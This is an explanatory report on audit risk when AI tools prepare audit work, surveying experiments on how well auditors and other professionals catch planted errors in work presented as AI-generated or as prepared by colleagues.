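Detection risk is the chance that the audit procedures miss a material misstatement, and it can differ greatly from the reviewer's miss rate. If a tool rarely errs, detection risk will be low even if the reviewer misses half of its errors. A reviewer who catches every error in the extracted terms still cannot find sales that the company never recorded if the team drew its sample from the sales ledger.

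Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that revenue is materially misstated, and the team believes its procedure would miss 10 per cent of such misstatements. The team would then put audit risk at 5 per cent. If the procedure actually misses 20 per cent, audit risk is 10 per cent, even though the audit file is the same.

A firm can underestimate audit risk by overestimating its reviewers, even if it has measured its tool perfectly. If the tool alone misses 40 per cent of material misstatements and the firm assumes that reviewers will catch three-quarters of those, it will expect the whole procedure to miss 10 per cent. If the reviewers catch only half, the procedure will miss 20 per cent, and the audit risk will be twice what the firm estimated.

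Overrating one procedure also leads auditors to cut back on others. The PCAOB's sampling standard splits the audit risk model into finer parts. For example, a company's controls might let half of all misstatements through, and the auditor's analytical procedures (comparisons of figures with what the auditor would expect) might miss 30 per cent of those. A detailed test that misses 33 per cent of the remainder then keeps audit risk at 5 per cent, assuming the worst about how prone the account is to misstatement. If an AI tool runs the analytical procedures and they actually miss 60 per cent, audit risk rises to 10 per cent, and the sample the auditor chose for the detailed test is too small.

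Multiplying the parts in this way assumes that they fail independently. If one language model does the work for both the analytical procedures and the detailed test, then in the worst case the test catches nothing that the procedures missed, and audit risk in the original example is 15 per cent instead of 5.

The PCAOB does not present the model as an exact formula, and auditors mostly use it to think about how much work to do. The model treats nonsampling risk as negligible because good planning, supervision and quality control can make it so. An AI error that a reviewer misses is a nonsampling error, so using the model for work done with AI tools means assuming that review is effective, which is in doubt.

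### The case for an imperfect tool

A firm need not reject a tool because some of its errors will go undetected. The FRC argues that these errors can be tolerated because expected audit risk may still be lower. Suppose that an AI procedure covers every transaction and misses 12 per cent of material misstatements after review, while a conventional sample misses 20 per cent. With the same 50 per cent risk of misstatement, audit risk is 6 per cent with the tool and 10 per cent with the sample. The sample would therefore produce the worse audit, even if people make fewer mistakes per contract.

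The argument is right, and it usefully corrects comparisons of AI with a perfect auditor. It applies to a given tool only if the 12 per cent is accurate, and that depends heavily on the reviewers. The figures below are again illustrations, for a tool that misses 40 per cent of material misstatements before review.

| Share of the tool's misses that reviewers catch | Misstatements the procedure still misses | Audit risk |
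|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10% | 5% |
| 70% | 12% | 6% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 30% | 28% | 14% |

The tool outperforms the sample only if reviewers catch more than half of what it misses. A firm that wants to rely on the FRC's argument therefore needs to know how often its reviewers catch errors under ordinary working conditions and how often the tool misses things in realistic contracts. It also needs a realistic estimate of the sample's miss rate, since people who read contracts miss things too.

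Both figures have to refer to the same misstatements, because a single average miss rate hides differences between types of problem. If 5 of a company's 1,000 contracts contain an unusual refund right, a random sample of 50 has a 77 per cent chance of including none of them, whereas a tool that reads every contract and recognises the wording will find all five. If 200 of the contracts contain the right, the sample is practically certain to include several, and a competent reader will spot the pattern. A tool that does not recognise the wording may miss all 200. Reading every contract therefore helps to find rare problems only if the tool can recognise them.

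The tool may also provide weaker evidence on each item than a detailed test would, so a firm that cut other procedures because the tool "covers everything" could lose the tool's whole advantage.

Another advantage of sampling is that an auditor can calculate the sampling risk of a statistical sample. Full coverage removes that risk but leaves nonsampling risk, which cannot be calculated in a comparable way. A firm may therefore be comparing a fairly reliable estimate of 20 per cent with an estimate of 12 per cent that rests on a few dozen test contracts and an assumption about reviewers. A small apparent advantage for the tool should carry little weight, though this is no reason to prefer the sample automatically.

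### The same error in many audits

Human mistakes tend to be scattered across audits. Suppose that 200 audit teams each face the same awkward type of clause, and that each team independently has a 5 per cent chance of misreading it. About ten audits will contain the error, and the number will rarely exceed 20. If all 200 teams instead use one tool, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it misreads this type of clause wherever it occurs, the expected number of affected audits is still ten, but usually none will be affected and occasionally all 200 will be.

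Real tools are less uniform than this, because language models can give different answers to the same question and companies word their contracts differently. But teams that use the same tool share its prompts, scoring thresholds and underlying model, as well as the training that tells reviewers what to look for. If that training omits a particular weakness, all 200 reviewers may overlook it, and comparing results between teams will show only that they agree.

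A single tool can be used in many audits. In its 2025 review of the six largest UK firms, the FRC found that most of their automated audit tools came from the firms' global organisations or were developed in the UK. Most of the six used certification processes set globally, and some UK firms did no further testing of tools that had passed. A flaw missed by one set of tests could therefore affect audits in many countries. It could also affect competing firms, since audit firms usually get their language models from outside developers and may well choose the same one.

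A firm can at least correct shared errors all at once, and with 200 teams using the tool, somebody is quite likely to notice them. If each team had only a 2 per cent chance of spotting the fault, independently of the others, there would be a 98 per cent chance that at least one would. That helps the other teams only if the one that spots it recognises that the tool is at fault and reports it, instead of just correcting its own workpaper, and if someone is responsible for collecting such reports. In 2025 the FRC was still encouraging firms to define who that should be for tools they deploy globally.

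## How auditors review work prepared by others and by AI

Long before audit firms used generative AI, accounting researchers measured how many errors auditors catch in one another's work. In a typical experiment, researchers write workpapers for an imaginary company, plant errors in them and ask auditors to review them. Because the researchers know where the errors are, they can calculate a detection rate, which nobody can do for a real audit file.

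Experiments on how auditors respond to software are more recent. Most test whether auditors act on a tool's output when it is right, rather than whether they notice when it is wrong.

### What reviewers find in colleagues' workpapers

Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010) summarised the earlier experiments in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* and concluded that reviewers rarely find more than half of the planted errors, even in highly simplified settings. The 75 per cent detection rate in some of the earlier illustrations would therefore be unusually high for people reviewing other people's work.

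The researchers plant two kinds of error. Mechanical errors are miscalculations or figures miscopied from elsewhere in the audit file. If a junior enters £3.1 million in the revenue workpaper when the ledger shows £1.3 million, anyone who compares the two can find the mistake. Conceptual errors are misapplied procedures, or misread results that lead the auditor to stop when more work is needed. For example, a junior might find three unexplained differences in a sample of 40 invoices and still conclude the sample supports the recorded revenue. Every number in that workpaper may be right, so the reviewer has to understand what the differences imply.

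The kind of error a reviewer tends to miss depends on rank. In an experiment Robert Ramsay published in 1994, managers did better than seniors on conceptual errors but worse on mechanical ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found the same pattern one level down. Seniors were more accurate than staff auditors, the juniors who normally prepare workpapers, at identifying conceptual errors but less accurate at identifying mechanical ones. Harding and Trotman concluded that auditors focus more on conceptual errors as they rise from staff to senior to manager. A manager may therefore be more likely than a junior to overlook a miscopied figure.

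Harding and Trotman also combined individual reviewers' results into pairs. A staff auditor and a senior together outperformed two seniors or two staff auditors. To see why, suppose a file contains ten mechanical and ten conceptual errors. The junior catches 60 per cent of the mechanical errors and 20 per cent of the conceptual ones, and the senior does the reverse. If their misses are independent, the mixed pair will find about 14 of the 20 errors, while two such seniors would find 12. (These rates are invented.)

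Industry knowledge also matters. As described earlier, Owhoso and colleagues found that seniors and managers complemented each other only in the industry they specialised in. Gold and colleagues cite that experiment for a detection rate of 75 per cent when specialists looked for errors common in their industry, and for rates below 50 per cent in more realistic conditions. The lower rates presumably reflect harder errors or auditors working outside their specialism.

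The professional literature once recommended that seniors and managers each look only for the errors they were thought to be best at finding. Bamber and Ramsay (1997), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, tested this by having 35 managers and 39 seniors review a realistic set of workpapers. Half looked only for the kind of error assigned to their rank, and the other half reviewed everything. The specialised reviewers were significantly less accurate. Bamber and Ramsay (2001), in *Workpaper Reviews*, reported that they also took longer on average. A firm that plans to have one person check an AI draft's citations and another its reasoning should probably test the idea first, although Bamber and Ramsay studied a different split.

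Reviewers also overestimate the accuracy of their own reviews. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) compared how confident reviewers were in their judgements about errors with how often those judgements were correct. Staff auditors and seniors were both overconfident, on both mechanical and conceptual errors. A reviewer's confidence that they checked a workpaper properly is therefore weak evidence that few errors remain.

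The 50 per cent rate in these experiments is only a rough benchmark, because it depends on how hard the researchers made the errors to find. Participants probably expected to find something wrong, which would have made them more alert than in their normal work. On the other hand, they were reviewing an unfamiliar company's files and could not ask the preparer what a number meant.

### Finding an error and reporting it

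A reviewer who notices an error still has to act on it, which is awkward if a more senior colleague has already approved the workpaper. Gold and colleagues studied this problem in an experiment with more than 190 auditors from six firms in Germany. Each participant imagined discovering an error that strongly suggested a material misstatement, after the detailed review was over but before the company published its financial statements.

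The researchers varied who had made the error, what kind it was and how the local office treated mistakes. In some versions the office discussed errors openly and tried to learn from them. In others it expected people to get things right the first time and blamed those who didn't. Auditors were more willing to report an error in the open office than in the blaming one, but only when a colleague had made it. They were also more willing to report their own errors than a colleague's, but only in the blaming office. Both effects appeared for mechanical errors but not for conceptual ones.

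Nobody knows how auditors would classify an AI tool's error. A junior might feel freer to report it, because no colleague would get into trouble. But if the junior has already approved the draft, the error is partly their own, and reporting it means admitting they missed it.

### What changes when a tool prepares the workpaper

If Harding and Trotman's results also apply to AI drafts, the juniors who review them will be fairly good at noticing a wrong figure but worse at noticing a misapplied rule. That weakness matters because faulty reasoning accounted for most of the classified failures in the July 2026 bookkeeping test described earlier.

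*FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark that has AI agents complete audit workpapers, provides evidence from closer to home. Auditors compared the agents' workpapers with reference versions that other auditors had completed, and repeated a few of the procedures. They identified four recurring types of error:

- Agents changed part of a workpaper without considering the effects elsewhere. In some cases they added numbers to a table that should not have counted towards the column total.
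- They did not search far enough. One example involved a shipping schedule that lacked the necessary detail. The agent concluded that the information was unavailable, although the full shipping log contained it.
- They evaluated the sources of evidence inadequately.
- They were reluctant to leave items open.

A careful junior could find the wrong total by adding up the column. The other errors take more experience to recognise, because the reviewer has to know that a company that ships goods will usually have a full log somewhere, or that an auditor should sometimes record that a question remains unanswered. The auditors who found these errors also had a completed reference workpaper to compare against. Reviewers on a live audit do not, so the benchmark shows what they would need to catch but not how often they would catch it.

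Junior auditors may also become worse reviewers if they no longer prepare workpapers. *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality* (Carrasco, 2016) studied an earlier version of this problem, in which audit firms moved basic tasks to service centres, often abroad. By 2011, some firms sent as much as a fifth of their core audit work off site. In 2013, a PCAOB official complained that novices were not getting experience in the fundamentals.

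In Carrasco's experiment, accounting students stood in for staff auditors. Some first prepared a set of audit tests while others reviewed one, and then everyone reviewed a second set of workpapers with planted errors. Those who had prepared the tests found more of the mechanical errors, which suggests that preparing similar work makes errors easier to see. Participants also did better when a high-ranking auditor was in the room, especially if they had prepared the tests. Because the preparation was a single task completed shortly before the review, the experiment cannot show what happens to someone who spends two or three years reviewing AI drafts without having prepared much work themselves.

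Review can also improve audit work before the reviewer sees it. Gold and colleagues cite several studies in which auditors did better work when they knew that someone would review it. This benefit is partly lost when AI writes the draft. A junior who expects a senior to open the contracts has a reason to read them carefully, but a language model has no career at stake, and telling it that a senior will check its work is at best a prompting technique. The expectation of review can still influence the junior who checks the draft, but by then the tool has already selected the documents and written the conclusion.

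Reviewers also use what they know about the preparer. According to Gold and colleagues, detection rates vary with the reviewer's familiarity with that person. A senior who has worked with a junior for a year may know that they are careful with figures but bad at lease terms, and will check the lease terms more closely. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005) found that auditors tailored their work to suit their reviewers, but were less aware that the people below them did the same. Seniors could presumably learn an AI tool's weaknesses as well, and might do so faster because every team uses the same tool, but a model update could suddenly make that knowledge out of date.

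### Following up a warning from an inherited test

Data analytic tests use statistics or charts to look for unusual patterns in a company's figures. Auditors often build these tests for a particular company and pass them on to their successors. Li, Brazel and colleagues (2026), in *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, examined whether inheriting a test makes auditors less likely to act on what it finds.

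In the experiment, 173 audit practitioners saw the results of a test in which a company's sales were mostly consistent with its other financial data and with industry trends. One section of the data did not fit, which was a possible sign of fraud. The researchers told some participants that they had developed the test themselves and others that they had inherited it. A third group had also inherited the test but received a memo explaining how its developers had built it. Participants estimated what the company's sales should have been, then decided whether the audit needed more work.

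AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that 54 per cent of auditors who had developed the test called for more work and took the matter to their supervisor or the company's management. Among those who had inherited the test, 26 per cent called for more work, and the figure was 34 per cent with the memo.

The difference between developing and inheriting the test is large, at roughly 16 people out of 58 if the three groups were about the same size. Li and colleagues attribute it to psychological ownership, in which people take more responsibility for something they feel is theirs, and a statistical analysis of the participants' responses supported this explanation. They also conclude that the memo reduces the problem, but the size of that benefit is much less certain because the 8-point improvement represents only about five people. Even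 with the memo, about two-thirds of the auditors did not pursue the warning.

Participants who failed to follow up the warning in the test's output were ignoring correct information from the software, so their mistake was not simply trusting it too much. An auditor who accepts an AI summary that reports no problems makes a different mistake, although in both cases the auditor does too little work.

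The experiment did not involve generative AI, but auditors who use an AI tool supplied by their firm's central team are in a similar position. If inheriting a tool reduces auditors' sense of ownership in the same way, teams using the FRC's hypothetical contract-scoring tool might be slow to investigate an odd pattern in its scores. A firm may have to accept this to get better prompts from its specialists. A junior who writes the prompt may feel more responsible for the result, but may also be more inclined to defend it.

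### When auditors discount good advice from AI

Regulators mostly worry that auditors will trust AI too much. Researchers have also found the opposite problem, called algorithm aversion. People sometimes give less weight to advice from a computer than to identical advice from a person, even after seeing that the computer is more accurate.

Distrust of AI can weaken an auditor's challenge to management. Suppose a bank estimates that it will lose £50 million on its loans, and the audit firm's AI system estimates £80 million. An auditor who dismisses the system's figure may feel appropriately sceptical about AI, but has in effect accepted the bank's more favourable estimate.

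Commerford, Dennis, Joe and Ulla published the best-known experiment on this in 2022. The working paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes how 170 seniors from Big Four firms audited a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount a bank sets aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. The audit firm's evidence indicated that the bank had set aside too little, overstating its earnings by $28 million. The firm and the bank disagreed about the value of the property securing the loans. The firm had used three price indices to update the values, and the bank had used only the two that produced the highest figures.

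All the participants received the same evidence, but half were told that it came from the firm's human specialists and half that it came from its AI system. The researchers also varied how the bank had made its estimate. In the more structured version, the bank applied detailed market data uniformly to all its loans. In the less structured one, it relied on the judgement of loan officers and credit analysts. Management did not want to change the estimate in either case. The participants then proposed an adjustment, with these average results:

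| How the bank made its estimate | Firm's evidence from human specialists | Firm's evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| More structured process | $19.81 million | $11.20 million |
| Less structured process | $22.13 million | $19.94 million |

When the bank's process looked rigorous, auditors who received evidence from the AI system proposed an adjustment just over half the size of that proposed by auditors who received it from human specialists. If the firm's figure of $28 million was right, the AI group would have left nearly $17 million of overstated earnings uncorrected, and the specialist group about $8 million. When the bank relied more obviously on judgement, the source of the firm's evidence made no significant difference.

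The researchers suggest that a structured, data-driven process made the bank's evidence seem stronger, and that auditors were more willing to let it outweigh evidence from an AI system than evidence from a colleague. Participants rated the bank's evidence more highly when the process was structured, whether their own firm's evidence came from the AI system or a colleague. But the higher rating led to smaller adjustments only among those with evidence from the AI system. The structure did not protect against bias, since the bank could change every property value by choosing a different index.

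Participants in both groups agreed that the audit firm considered its source credible, and their ratings did not differ significantly. A firm's approval of an AI system may therefore not be enough to make auditors weigh its evidence as heavily as a human specialist's.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the averages suggest. The researchers excluded 29 people who had misidentified the source of the evidence or the bank's method. When all 199 responses were included, the combined effect of source and structure was no longer statistically significant. Excluding inattentive participants is common practice, but a result that depends on it needs to be replicated. The experiment is also dated. Only 4 per cent of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, and the hypothetical system graded loans rather than writing text. Auditors who use a chatbot every day may react differently.

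Newer work suggests that auditors' aversion to AI depends partly on how they feel about their own skills. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with highly experienced auditors. Participants generally ranked analytical thinking and problem solving near the top of their professional skills, and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom. Audit firms, meanwhile, are telling these auditors that digital skills are the future of the profession.

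In the first experiment, some auditors wrote about their strongest skills and others about their weakest. All of them then assessed a discount rate that management had used to value an asset. A discount rate converts future income into a value today, and a lower rate gives a higher value. For example, an asset that brings in £10 million a year indefinitely is worth £100 million at a rate of 10 per cent and £125 million at 8 per cent. Management's rate was aggressive, and a valuation specialist warned the auditors of this. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same in every version of the case, but the specialist relied heavily on AI in some versions and less in others.

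Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI, and they considered the specialist less competent. Those who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice. The second experiment added a group who wrote about a neutral topic, their commute. According to Moone (2026), in *Study*, this group showed how auditors responded when nobody had threatened or bolstered their confidence. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave the AI-based advice more weight than this group did.

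Peecher and colleagues infer that auditors' apparent distrust of algorithms may be self-protection. Moone reports that the researchers recruited participants from several major audit firms in the Netherlands and had them complete the task on paper, in person, to limit distractions. The study was done carefully, with people who are hard to recruit. It also shows that auditors who dismissed the specialist were more willing to accept management's aggressive estimate.

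But the AI-supported advice was good in every version. Writing about their strengths helped auditors because it made them more receptive to a correct warning. It might also make them more receptive to a wrong one, which neither experiment tested. An auditor who accepted everything an AI tool produced would have done very well in both experiments and in the 2022 one, but would catch none of the tool's errors in practice.

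### Can auditors trust AI too much and too little?

How auditors treat AI output may well depend on the task. They might accept an AI tool's list of contract terms after a glance, then resist the same firm's AI system when its output conflicts with a valuation. Listing contract terms looks like clerical work, while experienced auditors expect their own judgement to count in valuation.

Convenience could also explain both. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, following up the warning meant more work, and in the other experiments, accepting the AI-supported evidence meant challenging management, so auditors who paid less attention to the software had an easier time. When an AI draft reports no problem with revenue, agreeing with it is easier. If this explanation is right, auditors will tend to doubt AI when it raises a problem and believe it when it finds none, which is the worst combination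 for audit quality. No experiment has tested this directly, and the finding that auditors discounted AI-based advice mainly when they felt threatened suggests that convenience is not the full explanation.

Sharing a task with software may reduce people's effort less than sharing it with another person. In *The effects of work division and technology on auditor engagement and performance*, Pearson (2025) had accounting students complete a task alone, share it with a colleague or share it with a technological tool. Those who shared it with a colleague performed significantly worse than the other two groups, apparently because they were less engaged. However, Pearson tested how well the students did their work, not whether they noticed mistakes in the tool's share.

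### Experiments with generative AI

We know of no experiment in which auditors reviewed generative AI output containing known errors, and no results comparing how well novices and experienced auditors identify fraud risks with the help of generative AI. Such work may exist, since accounting studies often circulate for years before publication, but for now we have no measurement of how often the review that audit firms rely on catches errors.

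The closest example of such a review is probably a small 2025 trial by ICAEW, in which a technical specialist criticised three chatbots' plans for auditing a fictional retailer. Besides the mistakes described earlier, the specialist noticed that one chatbot had assumed that a long relationship between a company and its auditor automatically meant lower risk. The trial shows that an expert who sets out to find faults in AI output can find important ones. The share of faults the specialist found is unknown, because nobody had counted them beforehand. A junior auditor with many other workpapers to finish the same day would also be working under rather different conditions.

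Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, which contains a design and predictions but no results. They suspect that using generative AI on one task makes auditors less motivated, and that their judgement then suffers on the next task, even if they do it without AI.

The proposal draws on self-determination theory, according to which people are motivated by having control over their work, feeling competent and feeling connected to others. Holmstrom and Peters think generative AI could weaken all three. It may take over decisions that auditors used to make, deprive them of practice and replace some of their conversations with colleagues.

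In the first planned experiment, junior auditors would examine a bank's estimates of its loan losses. Some would do the work themselves, while others would watch a ChatGPT-based tool do most of it before documenting the outcome. Both groups would spend the same amount of time and examine about the same number of loans. The researchers would then measure the participants' motivation and give them a short test of whether they stop to reflect before answering.

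The second experiment would use more senior auditors, if enough are available. After the loan task, they would evaluate another bank's estimate without AI. Some problems in the case would be plain from a single document, while others would emerge only when the auditor combined several pieces of information. The software would record how long each participant spent on each piece of information. Before this second task, Holmstrom and Peters would ask some participants to rank reasons for finding work rewarding, to test whether this restored their motivation. The researchers hope to recruit 120 people for each experiment.

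The design could reveal a drawback that ordinary tests of AI tools would miss. A tool might draft the revenue workpaper perfectly and still make the auditor less thorough when assessing the company's legal claims an hour later. But the experiments would not measure how well auditors review AI output, including how often they detect its errors, because the researchers plan to use a first task that the AI can complete without human intervention.

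Evidence from outside audit and several failures at the large accounting firms give reason for concern. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which teachers corrected a harsh grading error less often when they believed AI had made it. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* recounts that Deloitte Australia had to refund part of its fee to a government department in October 2025 after submitting a report with invented citations. Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem a month later. In May 2026, EY Canada recalled a report from the previous year because hallucinations affected up to 60 per cent of its references.

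None of these reports was an audit, and the firms' audit practices may review work more strictly. But invented references are among the easier errors to catch, since a reviewer only has to look them up, and these cases show that reviewers at large professional firms sometimes miss them. The cases don't show how often this happens, because reports whose reviewers removed the invented references don't make the news.

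### What accountants say about using generative AI

Surveys provide more information about attitudes than about performance. ICAS (2026), the professional body for Scottish chartered accountants, commissioned a year-long study of generative AI at Beever and Struthers, a mid-sized UK accounting firm now part of Menzies. Researchers from two business schools surveyed more than 200 accounting professionals there, interviewed 50 people and wrote four case studies.

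Among those surveyed, 72 per cent worried that generative AI could produce errors or make incorrect decisions. This suggests that most accountants at the firm knew they should check its output. But they may not have checked it well, given the overconfidence of workpaper reviewers. People can know that errors are common and still believe they have caught them all.

The most common uses of generative AI were writing emails and editing text (just over half of respondents), summarising meetings or documents (46 per cent), and helping with spreadsheets or other software (about a third). A poorly worded email does little damage, but a summary can leave out something important, and a faulty spreadsheet formula can affect every figure that depends on it. ICAS's figures cover the whole firm and do not show how much of this work was for audits.

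About three-quarters of respondents said that generative AI made their tasks faster, but only 22 per cent said that it had substantially increased their overall rate of work. Checking the output may have used up some of the time saved, or the tasks, such as writing emails, may have taken up only a small part of the working week. The survey answers are not enough to tell which explanation is right. To find out, a firm would have to record how long its staff spent on review.

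Other surveys find similar unease. Peecher and colleagues cite one by Caseware, in which 88 per cent of auditors thought AI tools risked undermining professional judgement and nearly half worried that AI could erode public trust in the profession. The University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* reports that auditors' views vary with their position, experience and involvement in their firm's digital projects. Some emphasised gains in quality and efficiency, while others feared that colleagues would rely on AI too heavily. If the people who know a tool best are also the most enthusiastic about it, those a firm chooses to review its output will understand its weaknesses but may be less inclined to look for them.

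## Whether people catch AI errors: experiments outside audit

Researchers in other fields have measured how well teachers, doctors, managers and online workers catch errors in output presented as AI-generated. Few of the participants were accountants and none were auditing, but some of the tasks resemble a junior auditor's work with an AI draft.

### Checking figures from company reports

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports. A statement above each table gave the company's emissions for a certain year and category, "according to the AI", and the worker decided whether the figure was correct. Auditors do much the same thing when they trace a figure in an AI draft back to its source.

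The researchers wrote the statements themselves so that they could control the errors, and no AI took part in the experiment. They modelled the errors on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables. Some figures had altered digits. Others were real figures from the wrong cell, so they belonged to another year or emissions category. A third kind of error broke the reporting rules shown at the bottom of every screen, which required, for example, that a figure cover the whole company and be an absolute amount, not a percentage.

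The first three tables served to give workers a good or bad impression of the AI, so only the other seven counted towards the results. Four of those seven came with a wrong figure. Workers judged about two-thirds of the seven correctly, which is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who rejected every figure without looking would have scored 57 per cent. How often they caught an error depended heavily on its type:

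| Type of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Altered digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong cell | About 77% |
| Breach of the reporting rules | 31% |

Workers did even worse on one correct figure, which 79 per cent of them wrongly flagged as an error. To recognise that it was correct, they had to know the difference between two methods of measuring emissions from purchased electricity.

These percentages come from the 2025 preprint. Beck, Eckman and colleagues published the experiment as *Bias in the Loop* in *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026. The published abstract gives the same sample size and main findings, but not the percentages.

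### Effort, bonuses and attitudes to AI

Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right value. Those who had to enter the value accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. They judged 68 per cent of the tables correctly, against 66 per cent for the other group, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics.

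Querying an AI draft usually takes an auditor more effort than typing a number. They may have to reread a contract, write a review note and ask the company for another document. If that effort discourages queries in the same way, more errors will get through. An overall accuracy figure could hide this, because a reviewer who accepts everything from a tool that gets 96 per cent of contract terms right is also 96 per cent accurate.

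Half the workers could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of £1.95 if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small, or the workers may already have been doing their best. Extra money also would not help someone who did not understand the reporting rules. The result is weak evidence of how a partner who could lose the right to sign audits would perform.

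It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. The researchers had expected early errors to make workers more suspicious and correct early figures to make them complacent. But three tables give workers little experience with a tool, and an auditor may use the same one for months without noticing a mistake.

Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, some of them answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more negative views were more accurate because they let fewer errors through, although they also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographics. However, fewer than half the workers had answered the questions, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have been better at the task for some other reason. Even so, a firm that chooses its keenest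 AI users as reviewers would do well to test how many errors they catch.

### How close the task is to audit

The order of difficulty in the table probably applies to audit better than the percentages do. Accountants should do better than 31 per cent on rules they use every day, but junior auditors in the workpaper experiments had the same difficulty with rules as the workers did.

The workers' job was easier than an auditor's in several ways. The source was on the same screen as the figure, and each screen had one claim to check. They did not have to look for omissions, such as a lawsuit missing from a summary of board minutes. They also checked only ten tables, so they had little time to get tired or bored.

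On the other hand, auditors know the subject, may know the company and can ask a colleague. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the suggestions made people worse at reading the tables. Some tables were difficult regardless of what the AI had supposedly said about them.

The biggest difference is the error rate. More than half the scored figures were wrong, and an audit firm would not approve a tool that failed anywhere near that often.

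### False alarms and rare errors

When errors are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber the errors that a reviewer catches. Suppose a reviewer catches two-thirds of wrong items and flags one in ten correct ones. Given 400 wrong items and 300 correct ones, the same proportions as in the experiment, the reviewer will flag about 267 wrong items and 30 correct ones, so nine flags in ten are justified. In the earlier illustration, an AI tool gets 40 of 1,000 contract terms wrong. The same reviewer will flag about 27 wrong terms and 96 correct ones, so only about one flag in five is justified.

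A junior whose queries usually prove unfounded will probably start raising fewer of them. That would save time and reduce the risk of someone changing a correct term, but would also let more real errors through.

People do shift in this direction when they look for rare things in images. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students knew what proportion of each batch was cancerous. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51 per cent of those on average. As cancerous cells became more common, students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms.

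In the batches with the fewest cancerous cells, groups of seven deciding by majority vote missed more of these cells than individuals did. This is because when each person is more likely than not to miss something, most of the group will usually miss it. Audit review does not work by majority vote, though, since one person's query is enough to stop a workpaper. If three people each have a 49 per cent chance of spotting an error, and their misses are independent, the chance that at least two spot it is about 48 per cent, but the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent.

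The rate people expect seems to matter as well as the true rate. Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. One image in five was cancerous, and people received feedback on a separate set of images mixed in with the rest. They missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when only a fifth were.

The students had to judge each cell image by eye, whereas an auditor can confirm whether an extracted date is correct by comparing it with the contract. In document review, the rarity of errors may reduce detection mainly by making auditors less likely to open the contract at all.

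*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested that decision on an AI reviewer instead of a person. The reviewer, a version of Anthropic's Claude, looked for planted errors in financial statements and could check one line at a time. Its instructions counted each check as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 per cent of the statements contained an error (27 minutes divided by 600). In nearly every review, the model checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near that threshold. It caught every error when it checked all nine lines, 48 per cent when it checked three and 32 per cent when it checked one.

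Although a tired junior differs from a model that follows stated values for checking time and missed errors, the same arithmetic applies to both. Skipping checks can be sensible if the tool is reliable and a missed error does little harm. If each missed error lost 100 hours instead of 10, full checking would be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.45 per cent. In an audit, the junior spends the 27 minutes checking, while the firm and investors bear most of the losses from a missed misstatement, so the error rate at which the junior finds checking worthwhile is likely to be too high.

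*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which argues for limits on how much AI output an organisation accepts, cites a theoretical result by Bastani and Cachon that as AI becomes more accurate, an organisation has to pay supervisors more to keep them vigilant. One plausible reason is that a careless supervisor of a very accurate system is seldom found out.

These results make it likely that a reviewer will catch a smaller share of errors from a good tool than from a poor one. They do not show how much smaller the share would be for accounting documents, which we must know to use the formula for errors that survive review.

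### Finance managers who reviewed budgets

A trial with finance and human resources (HR) managers came closer to professional review. Its registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), describes a plan to give managers documents with planted errors and vary only who had supposedly drafted them. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March 2026, reports the results.

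All participants had at least two years' professional experience and regularly reviewed documents like those in the trial. Finance managers received budget documents, and HR managers received job descriptions. They had 20 minutes to review as many of the five documents as they could. One group believed they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Another believed the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them, and a third believed they came from Alex, a human employee. The analysis covered 813 people, 713 of whom submitted reviewed documents.

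Managers in the AI tool group caught 41 per cent of the errors on average, and about 70 per cent of the problems they flagged were real. In a set of documents with ten errors, such a manager would find about four and also flag one or two passages that were fine. The averages hardly differed between the three groups, so managers were about as careful when they thought the author was human. The 41 per cent is in line with the workpaper experiments, in which reviewers rarely found more than half of the planted errors. The time limit probably lowered the detection rate, but auditors also work under time limits in the busy season.

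Wiles and colleagues also examined how well managers judged their own reviews. Nearly everyone asked for a second reviewer when it was free. The researchers then introduced a reward for asking after catching fewer than half the errors, and a penalty for asking after catching more than half. Only 46 per cent of the AI tool group now asked, and only 58 per cent made the right choice, not much better than chance. If auditors are no better at this, a firm cannot rely on them to ask for help when their own review has been poor.

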